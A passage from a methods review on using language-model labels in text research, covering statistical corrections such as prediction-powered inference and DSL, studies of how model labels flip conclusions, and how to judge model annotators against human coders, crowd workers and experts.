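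In the original example, λ is about 0.75, and the estimate becomes 25.3 percent, with an interval of 21.5 to 29 percent. For the poor model, λ is 0.09, so the team would be relying almost entirely on the human labels. Power tuning makes the result essentially no worse than using human labels alone, but this guarantee holds only for large samples because the team has to estimate λ from its own checks.

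The possible gain depends on the correlation *r* between human and model labels. If the collection is much larger than the sample, *n* checks give about as much precision as *n*/(1 − *r*²) human labels alone. In the example *r* is 0.79, so 200 checks are equivalent to about 520 human labels. If *r* were 0.5, they would be equivalent to only 267. When people and the model use a label equally often, *r* equals Cohen's kappa, so a model with a kappa of 0.5 reduces the human labelling needed by only a quarter.

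### Correcting a regression

The team can also correct each group of years separately. If it checks 100 articles from each group and finds errors at exactly the expected rates, the shares fall from 32 and 28 percent to 25 percent in both groups, and the false finding disappears. But the interval for the difference is about 8 points either way, so the team would usually miss a real difference of 4 points. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take well over a thousand checks.

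Egami and colleagues developed design-based supervised learning (DSL) for regressions with several explanatory variables, such as year, newspaper and region. A statistical model first learns from the checked articles to predict the human label from the language model's label and these variables. It produces a prediction *g* for every article. To keep an article's own human label from influencing its prediction, the researchers split the collection into parts and predict each part from the others. They then calculate a corrected outcome:

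corrected outcome = *g* + (*R*/π)(*H* − *g*)

*R* is 1 if people checked the article and 0 if they did not, and π is the probability that they would check it. If people check 200 of 10,000 articles at random, π is 0.02. Suppose *g* is 0.8 for one article. If nobody checks it, the corrected outcome is also 0.8. If reviewers check it and find no protest, the corrected outcome is 0.8 + 50 × (0 − 0.8) = −39.2. That is not a possible label, but the average over both cases, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × (−39.2) = 0, which is the reviewers' answer. The researchers then run the regression on the corrected outcomes instead of the labels.

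The average is correct even if the prediction *g* is badly wrong, because *g* cancels out, but only if π, the probability that an article is checked, is correct. Suppose the team checks 100 of the 3,000 articles labelled "protest" and 100 of the 7,000 labelled "no protest", and finds 23 false protests and 3 missed ones. With inverse-probability weighting, the corrected share is 25.2 percent. If the team ignored the probabilities, it would subtract 20/200, or 10 points, from the model's 30 percent and report 20 percent.

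If reviewers had picked articles that looked odd, the team could not have calculated the weights. If reviewers had checked only articles labeled "protest", the team would not have found the protests the model missed and would have reported about 23 percent.

DSL assumes that the human labels are correct and that the whole collection is available when the team draws its sample, but it assumes nothing about the model's errors. Egami and colleagues tested it with 100 human labels per dataset. On a misinformation dataset, where the language model was 78 percent accurate, the uncorrected share was off by 9 points and its 95 percent interval almost never contained the true value. The DSL interval contained it 96 percent of the time, and DSL's typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for human labels alone. On a toxicity dataset, where the model was only 57 percent accurate, DSL barely improved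 on human labels alone (4.9 points against 5.0).

Gligorić and colleagues' method, confidence-driven inference, also chooses which texts people should label. The language model labels each text and gives a probability that the label is right. As human labels come in, a second model learns to predict the language model's error from this confidence, and texts with larger predicted errors are more likely to be sent to people. The method uses the known probability that each text was selected to weight its human label, and it applies power tuning.

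In tests with GPT-4o on politeness, news bias and the climate headlines, 500 human labels used this way were worth at least 650 ordinary ones, and about 2,100 in one of the five analyses. Random sampling with λ fixed at 1 did worse than human labels alone in both politeness analyses. Confidence-driven inference is valid even when the model's stated confidence is misleading, but people may then be given the wrong texts to label, and the results may be less precise than with random sampling. People must also be able to label any text the procedure selects, which may be difficult for rare languages, and the texts must still represent what the researchers want to study.

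### How often model labels change a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often replacing human labels with model labels changes a conclusion. They had 18 models label the texts from 37 tasks in 21 published datasets, using at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted a result from model labels as wrong if it differed from the human-label result in significance or direction.

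Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31 percent of cases, and labels from the smallest models in about 50 percent. Each figure is the average of two error rates. When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels did show one 26 percent of the time. When the human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32 percent of the time and reversed it 4 percent of the time. Even when they gave a significant result in the right direction, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41 percent on average.

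Accurate labels reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not remove it. On one task, a model with an F1 score of 0.96 still led to wrong conclusions 16 percent of the time. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that models with similar headline scores can differ enough to affect scientific conclusions. Baumann and colleagues found that errors were most common when the *p*-value was close to 0.05. Prompt length and the use of examples in prompts explained very little of the variation in errors, although their full statistical model accounted for only 15 percent of it.

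A researcher could also exploit these differences deliberately. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, this was still true for 70 percent. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompts in advance and reporting every combination tried. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the analysis and then running it on the next model released, which nobody can have tried beforehand. This prevents cherry-picking, but the next model might also mistake rallies for protests, so the team would still need human checks.

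Baumann and colleagues tested GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma. Much stronger models now exist, so the 31 percent figure is not an estimate for today's models. Larger models did better in their study, but with diminishing returns. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced Llama's error rate from 37 to 32 percent.

In the essay *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card accepts that the choice of model and prompt can change a result but questions how Baumann and colleagues count errors. They treat the human labels as correct, although a strong model may be more reliable than some crowd workers. About half of their hypotheses came from splitting texts by features such as whether they contain a certain word, and that word could influence the model's label. Card also doubts that a non-significant result in the human data means there is no difference, since most social groups differ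 at least slightly. He suggests looking separately at the study's random splits, where any systematic difference must be false.

These objections weaken the 31 percent figure more than they weaken the evidence of instability. If two reasonable models lead to opposite conclusions from the same texts, at least one conclusion is wrong, regardless of the human labels.

### Correction compared with human labels alone

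Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce these errors. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate fell to about 10 percent. Simply replacing some model labels with human ones left it at 30 percent or more. Confidence-driven inference reduced it to the intended 5 percent with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL reduced it substantially.

Both corrections missed many more real effects than the uncorrected mix of human and model labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. The uncorrected mix detects more real effects partly because it produces so many significant results. The protest team faced the same trade-off when its corrected interval became too wide to show a real 4-point difference.

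More surprisingly, the corrections did not beat human labels alone. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall error rate was about 20 percent, the best average result in the study. In theory, adding model labels should help or at least do no harm. Card calls this a mystery and suspects that a few unusual cases may have distorted the average. He also cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which DSL usually needed 800 to 1,000 human labels before it helped.

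Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, got a more favourable result. They compared DSL, prediction-powered inference and expert labels alone on four datasets, using labels from four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. On average, both corrections gave regression coefficients closer to those from the fully labelled data than expert labels alone did, and DSL usually came closest. But on a misinformation dataset, DSL did worse than expert labels alone at every sample size. The researchers couldn't explain why, and agreement between the model and the experts did not predict it.

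The two studies measured different things. An estimate can move closer to the truth without becoming significant, which would count as an improvement for Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues but not for Baumann and colleagues. Sample size probably matters too. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues started at 200 expert labels because the corrections were unstable below that, while Baumann and colleagues used as few as 25. Several of Baumann's datasets contained only a few hundred texts, which left few unchecked texts to add information to a correction.

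The comparison favours correction more when the models are newer. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to label opinion in news sentences, hate speech and types of protest event. They compared corrected regression estimates with estimates from the same number of human labels alone, but did not repeat Baumann's count of wrong conclusions. DSL had a smaller typical error than human labels alone in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Prediction-powered inference without power tuning did worse than human labels alone for all three models on the hate speech and protest data.

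On the protest data, the uncorrected labels had the smallest typical error, at 3.4 to 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for DSL and 5.2 for the 450 human labels alone. The models' errors caused so little bias that correcting for it added more error through noise than it removed. But a team can't tell this from the model labels, and the uncorrected estimate has no valid interval. More human labels would reduce the error of the corrected estimate but not that of the uncorrected one.

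Wang and Li found an inexpensive way to improve the correction. They asked each model for the probability of every category and kept these probabilities instead of just the most likely label. This distinguishes an article with a 51 percent chance of reporting a protest from one with a 99 percent chance. It reduced DSL's typical error in all nine cases, by 0.6 to 4.1 percent. At the smaller budgets they highlight for the opinion and protest data, the improvement was equivalent to 6 to 12 percent of the human labels. The probabilities had to help predict the human labels, but they did not have to be accurate. Without human correction, they were better than plain labels in only five of the nine cases.

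### When the human labels are also wrong

All of these corrections move the result towards what the reviewers would have found if they had read everything. If reviewers overlook one protest in ten and raise no false alarms, the corrected share will be around 22.5 percent instead of the true 25, however many articles they check. A narrow interval around 22.5 would be just as misleading as the uncorrected one around 30. Wang and Li acknowledge that their methods can't remove errors that the reference labels share.

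*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a second correction for teams that can afford an expert for only some of the checked items. A model labels everything, ordinary reviewers label a random sample, and an expert adjudicates a random part of that sample. The expert's decisions correct the reviewers' labels, which then correct the model's.

In the protest example, the reviewers' labels lowered the model's estimate from 30 percent to 25 percent. Suppose an expert then rereads 50 of the 200 articles, chosen at random, and finds 14 protests where the reviewers had found 12. The reviewers undercounted by 2 in 50, or 4 percentage points, so the estimate rises to 29 percent. The interval becomes much wider because the estimate of the reviewers' error comes from only 50 articles. Chew and Williams' full method narrows the interval by learning to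 predict the expert's decision from the reviewers' labels and the model's score.

Each checked article must have a known chance of going to the expert, even if the reviewers agreed on it. Chew and Williams allow a team to send the expert more disagreements than agreements, as long as it sends some of both and records the selection probabilities.

In simulations and in tests on Wikipedia comments, the method's estimates had 10 to 17 percent less error than estimates that used only the expert labels, provided the ordinary labels were informative. The intervals contained the target value about as often as they should. That target is the label the adjudication process would assign, so the method can't correct for an expert who misunderstands what counts as a protest.

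Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, use no reference labels. They use at least three imperfect sets of labels, for example from different language models, and infer how accurate each set is from the pattern of agreement among them.

A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose each model is equally accurate on protests and other articles, and the models make their errors independently. If models 1 and 2 have accuracies *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

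2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2*p*<sub>1</sub> − 1)(2*p*<sub>2</sub> − 1)

Three models give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. If models 1 and 2 agree on 78 percent of articles, 1 and 3 on 74 percent, and 2 and 3 on 71 percent, the left-hand sides are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Then (2*p*<sub>1</sub> − 1)² = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. Assuming that all three models do better than chance, model 1 is 90 percent accurate, model 2 is 85 percent accurate and model 3 is 80 percent accurate.

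The calculation fails if the models share errors. Suppose all three mislabel the same tenth of the articles, perhaps those about campaign rallies, and behave as before on the rest. Model 1 is now right only 81 percent of the time. But the shared mistakes count as agreement, so the same calculation puts its accuracy at 91 percent.

Egami and Shin's method relaxes the independence assumption by allowing models to share errors, as long as measured features of the text, such as its length or a numerical representation of its content, account for those errors. It also allows accuracy to vary from text to text. Egami and Shin recommend using models from different families with different prompts. With more than three sets of labels, a statistical test can reveal some violations of the assumption. But if every model treats rallies as protests, their labels may be fully consistent with one another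 and still measure the wrong thing.

A team without reference labels has to make an assumption about the models' errors. DSL needs no such assumption, but it depends on the human labels being right. Egami and Shin regard the two approaches as complementary and describe how to combine them when some reference labels are available.

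## Studies of agreement: whether human labels can serve as the standard

Every correction that relies on human labels assumes that the reviewers are right, and so does every accuracy score. If a reviewer labels an article about a candlelit vigil "no protest" and the model labels it "protest", the score counts this as the model's error, even if the reviewer made a mistake or the codebook allows both readings. Researchers disagree about whether that is fair. Some treat human labels as the standard a model has to meet, while others hold that people and models can both misread the same ambiguous texts.

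### The case for human labels

Many qualities that researchers measure depend on how people respond. A search result is relevant if it helps the person searching, and a remark is offensive if people take offence at it, so a model that disagrees with everyone about such things is wrong. Dietz and colleagues therefore call an LLM judge valid only if its scores match human intuition and reflect a system's usefulness to real people.

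They also show what can happen when a model sets the standard. They took the entries from a 2024 competition for search systems and used an LLM judge to reorder each system's results. Then they scored the reordered results twice, once with the same judge's labels and once with people's. The reordering improved the results according to the human labels, but the judge's labels greatly overstated their quality. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with the judge's labels and only 0.68 to 0.72 with people's. The two sets of labels also gave different answers about which of two systems was better in 18 percent of comparisons, more than twice as often as before the reordering.

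Using a model as the standard also limits what an evaluation can detect, because a system better than that model loses points wherever the two differ. Human labels have the same weakness once systems become better than the labelers.

Human labels seem most natural as the standard in specialist fields. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, scored six models against labels that experts in finance, law and biomedicine had agreed on. The four models without extended reasoning averaged 64 to 69 percent accuracy, and the two reasoning models did only slightly better. Much stronger models now exist, and the scores are hard to interpret because Tseng and colleagues compared the models only with the experts' consensus. If a single expert matched that consensus 70 percent of the time, a model that scored 69 percent would be about as accurate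 as an expert.

### People and models as readers of the same texts

Nakamura, Tan and Yean argue in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that a text has no meaning independent of its readers. A codebook can narrow the range of reasonable readings, but some texts will remain borderline, and a model can differ from a person on those without being wrong. If this is correct, models should agree with people about as often as people agree with one another, and both kinds of disagreement should occur on the same texts.

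Nakamura and colleagues took one yes/no question from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts at random for each study. Thirteen models, ranging from Mistral 7B, released in 2024, to GPT-5.5, labelled the texts. The three authors, all doctoral students, labelled the same texts independently from the same codebooks, without discussing difficult cases.

The three people agreed almost perfectly on some questions and no better than chance on others. These are six of the 14:

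| What the coders looked for | Krippendorff's alpha | Average agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 99% |
| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 88% |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.46 | 85% |
| Commercial issues | 0.37 | 90% |
| An adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 64% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53% |

Some alphas, such as the one for commercial issues, are low partly because the category is rare. But for emotive rhetoric, the coders disagreed on almost half of the texts.

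Models agreed more with people when people agreed more with each other. Nakamura and colleagues showed this by splitting the tasks into the seven with the highest human alpha and the seven with the lowest. They also held out each person's labels in turn and compared how often the models matched them when the other two people agreed and when they disagreed.

| | Tasks with human alpha above 0.4 | Tasks with human alpha below 0.4 |
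|---|---|---|
| Average alpha among people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between models and people, excluding Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models match the third person when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models match the third person when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |

The models' labels also differed from one another more often on texts that people labeled differently. Two models picked at random gave different labels 8 to 9 percent of the time when the three people were unanimous, and 26 or 27 percent of the time when they were split.

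Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote the codebook for one of the least reliable tasks, identifying advice to US leaders about an adversary's domestic politics, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models agreed with them at 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions. Part of the people's improvement may have come from labelling the same texts a second time, using rules they had written themselves, an advantage the models didn't have.

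### The crowd workers

The study also included 165 crowd workers, people recruited online for paid tasks. Each worker labelled 20 texts from one study, the 10 on which the models agreed most and the 10 on which they agreed least. On these texts, the workers' average alpha with the three coders was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models. The models agreed with the coders more than the workers did in 11 of the 14 studies.

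Like the models, crowd workers disagreed more on texts that divided the three coders. Their agreement with one another, measured by alpha, rose from 0.05 with the old codebook to 0.36 with the clearer new one, although only 10 people used the old version and 12 the new. Their agreement with the coders rose from 60 to 66 percent, which could be chance. Education, political knowledge and time spent did not reliably predict how well a worker did.

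But ambiguity can't explain all of the crowd's disagreement. For two of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues also had five subject specialists label the 20 texts. On the easy texts, pairs of specialists agreed 93 percent of the time and pairs of models 99 percent. Pairs of crowd workers agreed only 60 percent of the time, not much better than the 50 percent that coin tosses would give on a yes/no question. Most of the workers' disagreement on these texts probably came from carelessness or misunderstanding, so crowd labels would be a poor standard for judging the models.

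### What equal agreement does not prove

The human benchmark in this study was probably low. The coders had no training or practice round, and they never discussed their coding, because a discussion would have given them information that the models lacked. Ordinary coding teams train, practise and discuss, and Nakamura and colleagues accept that a trained team would probably agree more. The coders were also testing their own hypothesis. They had drafted the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models in the test, so the wording may have suited models.

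A further check answers some of these concerns. The three authors and the 13 models labelled texts from three other studies, using codebooks that other researchers had written. In two of the studies, the original coders agreed with one another at average alphas of 0.45 and 0.56, and the best models agreed with those coders at 0.44 and 0.57. In the third, on political violence in Pakistan, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached alphas of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, while the authors reached 0.46.

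It is harder to tell whether the disputed texts are ambiguous or just difficult. A question about tax law might divide both students and models and still have one correct answer. The specialists' labels provide some evidence of ambiguity. In two studies, pairs of specialists agreed only 60 percent of the time on the ten texts per study that most divided the models. That result covers only 20 texts and may not apply to the other 12 studies.

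Equal agreement also doesn't rule out errors that people and models share, such as mistaking campaign rallies for protests. Agreement rates can be identical even when people and models make quite different errors. Suppose two reviewers each mislabel a random 5 percent of articles. They will agree with each other on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent. If rallies make up 5 percent of the articles, a model whose only mistake is to label every rally a protest will also agree with each reviewer on 90.5 percent. The reviewers' mistakes are spread evenly over all years, but the model's fall mostly in election years and create a false difference between election years and other years.

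Across their 37 tasks, Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between how well people agreed and how often model labels led to a wrong conclusion. Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement on individual texts, whereas Baumann and colleagues measured whether a regression gave the same conclusion with model labels as with human ones, which helps to explain why their results seem to conflict. Which texts a model gets wrong can affect a regression's result as much as how many it gets wrong.

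The missing correlation is weak evidence about ambiguous texts, because Baumann and colleagues had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed. Average alpha on the remaining texts was 0.91, which left little variation in agreement to analyse. Even the best models still led to wrong conclusions in almost a third of cases, and it is hard to attribute all of these errors to ambiguity when the texts known to divide annotators were gone. Some ambiguous texts probably remained, since many of the tasks had only one human label per text, which cannot reveal disagreement.

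### Bounds for ambiguous texts

If some articles have no single correct label, the share of articles that report a protest has no single correct value either. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. The lower bound counts every ambiguous article as "no protest", and the upper bound counts every one as "protest":

(1/*N*) Σ (1 − *A*<sub>i</sub>) *Y*<sub>i</sub> ≤ protest share ≤ (1/*N*) Σ [(1 − *A*<sub>i</sub>) *Y*<sub>i</sub> + *A*<sub>i</sub>]

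Suppose reviewers read 200 random articles to estimate the share that report a protest. They find 40 that clearly do, 140 that clearly don't and 20 that could go either way. The share in this sample is between 40/200 and 60/200, or 20 to 30 percent. Reading more articles would narrow a confidence interval, but only a clearer codebook can narrow this range, because it comes from the ambiguous articles.

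The team can estimate the share of ambiguous articles without having people review all 10,000. It can have several models label every article, use the share on which they disagree as a rough estimate, and correct that estimate with the random sample, much as prediction-powered inference corrects a share. If the models disagree on 15 percent of all articles and on 30 of the 200 in the sample, but reviewers find only 20 of those 200 ambiguous, the corrected estimate is 15 + (20 − 30)/200 × 100 = 10 percent. The bounds will then be about 10 points apart.

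Even a small share of ambiguous items can make a comparison between groups uncertain. Suppose 22 percent of election-year articles and 20 percent of articles from other years clearly report a protest, and another 10 percent of each group are ambiguous. If the ambiguous articles count as protests only in election years, the election-year share is 12 points higher. If they count only in the other years, it is 8 points lower.

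Nakamura and colleagues found the same problem in real data. A published study had concluded that permanent members of the UN Security Council were more likely than other countries to describe climate change as a security threat. The three authors read 200 random passages from the speeches and judged 24 ambiguous. One called climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival" but did not mention the Security Council, which was part of the study's definition. The ambiguous passages left even the direction of an estimated effect uncertain. DSL gave much narrower intervals because it assumes that every passage has one correct label.

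These bounds are deliberately cautious, because they allow two similar articles to receive opposite labels if one comes from an election year, which no sensible codebook would permit. If the protest team counted all ambiguous articles as protests, or none of them, the difference in the example would be 2 points in both cases. The bounds can also be too narrow, because they leave out shared errors on texts that everyone thinks are clear and because reviewers may not notice that a text is ambiguous.

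### When a model may replace an annotator

A team may only need to know whether a model would do the job as well as another person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a rule for deciding this. It requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. For the protest labels, the test would work like this:

1. Three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, label the same 100 articles, and so does the model.
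2. The team sets Ana's labels aside. For each article, it checks whether Ana or the model agrees with more of the remaining people, Ben and Chloe.
3. It calculates how often the model does at least as well as Ana, and how often Ana does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. A statistical test checks whether the model's rate is higher than Ana's rate minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.
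5. The team repeats this for Ben and Chloe and adjusts for having run three tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, which here means two of the three.

Suppose the model is closer to Ben and Chloe on 12 articles, Ana is closer on 15, and they tie on 73. The model's rate is 85 percent and Ana's is 88 percent. With an allowance of 0.15, the *p*-value is about 0.01, which is low enough for a win if the model does equally well against a second annotator. With an allowance of 0.1, the *p*-value is about 0.09 and the model loses, so the same labels could pass if Ana is a trained student but fail if she is a crowd worker.

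Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. A team should therefore fix and justify the allowance before seeing the results. It should also test each kind of judgement separately. When rating images of skin lesions, for example, the models passed on colour features but struggled with shape features such as asymmetry.

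A team could make the test easier by choosing poor annotators, so Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting who the annotators were and how well they agreed. Even with good annotators, the test measures how close a model is to the group. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for category labels, a model gets the best possible score by always giving the majority's answer, even when the majority is wrong. The test therefore still uses people as a group as the standard, although it no longer treats any one person's label as correct.

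The original test needs the same people to label many of the same items, which is often impractical with crowd workers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one at random with the model's label and recalculates alpha. By default, the model may increase disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, by up to a tenth. If alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall to 0.56. The model passes if the test rules out a larger fall. About 100 items are often enough for the test.

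The 18 models passed in 35 percent of 201 model-dataset pairings with a standard prompt, and in 47 percent with each model's best prompt. Results varied greatly by task. Every model passed at judging sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people agreed very well (alpha 0.90).

One image dataset had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test picked out accurate models. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

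The test is unreliable when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test unless alpha is at least 0.2. The emotive rhetoric task, with an alpha of −0.02, falls below that minimum. Omar and colleagues also acknowledge that a bias shared by people and models is a problem for any test based on human labels.

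### Validating the judge in a safety evaluation

The safety evaluation *EUDAIMONIA* shows how to compare an LLM judge with people without assuming that any one person is right. Six annotators each labelled 30 model responses, deciding whether each response broke a particular rule. Two people labelled each of the 90 responses, so the researchers could compare the judge's agreement with people (86.7 percent) with people's agreement with each other (88.9 percent). The sample is too small to settle which is higher. The 95 percent interval for agreement between people runs from about 81 to 94 percent, so the judge could be several points worse than a human annotator or slightly better.

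A comparison like this is fair only if the judge's agreement with people is measured the same way as people's agreement with one another. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in chatbot answers, the judge agreed with people more closely than people agreed with one another. The likely reason is that the researchers compared the judge with the average of three people's scores but compared people with one another individually. If two individual raters correlate at 0.40, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.67 by the Spearman-Brown formula. A judge exactly as good as one more rater would then correlate with that average at √(0.40 × 0.67), or about 0.52, which is higher than the 0.40 between two people even though the judge is no better than a person.

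Agreement can also depend on the kind of prompt. For *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow the norms of research integrity, three people labelled 997 responses to five kinds of prompt and were unanimous on 88.3 percent. Agreement was lowest for covertly framed prompts, both among the people and between the people and the LLM judges.

Agreement rates can also depend on whether people see the judge's verdicts before settling on their own. *DailySafe* (2026), which tests safety in everyday conversations that include images, used Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. The model's safety verdicts matched people's on 269 of 300 randomly chosen conversations (89.7 percent), a figure the researchers calculated after inspecting the disagreements one by one. If reviewers reconsider only the cases where they disagree with a judge, every yes/no verdict they change becomes an agreement, so the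 rate can rise but not fall. Blind labelling, in which people don't see the judge's verdicts, avoids this problem.

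## Comparisons of reviewers: experts, crowd workers, students and authors

The quality of human labels depends on who produces them. A research team can hire specialists, train students, recruit crowd workers online or do the reviewing itself. Comparisons of these groups suggest choosing reviewers by what they must know or do to settle a particular question. Professional titles are a poor guide to whether reviewers will agree with one another or check a claim properly.

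### What a crowd majority can replace

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, studied comments on the TikTok accounts of German political parties. Reviewers decided whether each comment was hostile to immigrants, which is difficult because a comment can oppose immigration policy without attacking immigrants. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 comments. At least three of them labelled each comment in a subset of 1,200, and their majority answer became the reference label.

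To test the majority labels, an independent specialist relabelled 120 of the 1,200 comments without seeing the crowd's answers.

| Crowd workers' answers | Comments | Specialist agreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 81 | 78 (96.3%) |
| Split | 39 | 28 (71.8%) |
| All | 120 | 106 (88.3%) |

Kappa for all 120 comments was 0.73. The specialist also agreed with individual workers more than the workers agreed with one another (average kappa 0.65 against 0.47). We would expect this if everyone was judging the same thing but the workers did so less consistently than the specialist. A majority vote helps in that situation.

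A majority of screened workers can replace a specialist on clear comments but not on split ones, so the team can use split votes to choose which comments the specialist reviews. A specialist who reviewed only the 39 split comments would have found 11 of the 14 disagreements with a third of the work, but would have missed the other three because the workers were unanimous on them.

Majority voting also can't make up for missing context. Neither the workers nor the specialist saw the TikTok videos that the comments responded to, and the specialist noted that some comments were unclear without them.

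The result also depends on which workers do the labelling. One worker labelled 37 percent of comments hostile, while another labelled fewer than 18 percent. On comments about welfare and economic competition, the strictest worker labelled 65 percent hostile, and the others labelled 18 to 33 percent. Hakimi and colleagues did not screen workers for political views, so six other people might have produced different majorities on such topics. The remaining 3,800 comments had only one label each, so each label depended on which worker received the comment.

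Hakimi and colleagues used those 3,800 labels to train classifiers, smaller models that sort comments automatically. Training on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2 gave better classifiers in three of four cases, at about a tenth of the cost. This suggests that researchers with a limited budget for human labels should prioritize evaluation over training.

### Screening reviewers and piloting the question

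Crowds vary widely, and the workers in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* often disagreed even on easy texts. Hakimi and colleagues recruited eight proficient German speakers through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and kept six after a qualification test of 50 comments.

They excluded one worker for failing attention checks, items that tell the worker which answers to select. Missing one of the three checks put this worker below the 80 percent pass mark. The other excluded worker passed the checks but rarely agreed with anyone on whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively (average kappa 0.13).

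A failed attention check suggests that a worker isn't reading. Disagreement with other workers is weaker grounds for exclusion, because the worker may have misunderstood the rules or may hold a reasonable minority view, and removing them raises measured agreement either way. It is safer to score candidates against answers that an expert has settled and explained beforehand.

A test of 50 items can weed out careless candidates but can't rank good ones. Someone who gets 45 right could have a true accuracy from about 79 to 96 percent. The test also needs enough examples of each answer. Only about 22 percent of the reference comments were hostile, so on a random selection, a candidate who always answered "not hostile" would score about 78 percent.

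Reviewers' standards can change after they pass a test. Between a 200-comment pilot and the main round, the share of comments that one worker labeled hostile fell from 30 to 16.5 percent, while another's rose from 34 to 37 percent. The rounds used different comments, but that should have moved both workers' shares in the same direction. Both workers passed every attention check in the main round, so the checks did not reveal the change, but repeating some of the test items later might have revealed it.

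The wording of the question probably mattered at least as much as the choice of workers. In an earlier pilot, ten other workers had answered only whether each comment was anti-immigrant. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers, was only 0.175. Hakimi and colleagues read the disagreements and found that workers differed on when criticising a policy became attacking people. They replaced the question with two, asking whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed these groups negatively.

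With the new questions, agreement in the 200-comment pilot was 0.49 (Krippendorff's alpha). Part of the gain may have come from the new workers and the stricter screening. But GPT-5.2's average agreement with the workers' labels, calculated topic by topic, also rose from 74 to 79 percent when it answered the two questions instead of one.

Lay reviewers, experts and models can each help to write the criteria. In this study, lay workers' disagreements showed where the rule was unclear. The specialist supplied finer distinctions, describing some comments as a "restrictive position, but no clear derogation". A remaining weakness emerged when the models applied the rule to thousands of comments. On border control, every version of the model labelling marked a larger share of comments as hostile than the workers did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. A team that tests a draft codebook with all three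 before finalising it can find problems that any one of them would miss.

### Experts who disagree

Qualified experts do not always agree. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, asked two practising clinicians and a psychology researcher about biased patterns of thinking, such as concluding from one bad interview that you will never find work.

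The experts read 101 messages from people seeking a therapist's advice, all of which GPT-4 and earlier human annotators had labelled differently. They saw both labels in random order, without knowing their source, and could accept one, both or neither, or agree partly with one. Agreement (kappa) was 0.44 between Experts 1 and 2, 0.16 between Experts 1 and 3, and 0.11 between Experts 2 and 3.

The experts disagreed partly about when to give a label. Expert 3 rejected both labels for 45 percent of the messages, compared with 5 and 9 percent for the other two. Sharma and colleagues point out that many messages described events or feelings without stating any thoughts, and that a therapist would normally ask questions before naming a distortion. Rejecting both labels may have been the most careful answer. The experts would probably have agreed more on ordinary messages, since these 101 had already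 received conflicting labels.

GPT-4 was much more consistent, with a kappa of 0.78 across five runs. This doesn't make it a better judge than the experts, because it can make the same mistake in every run.

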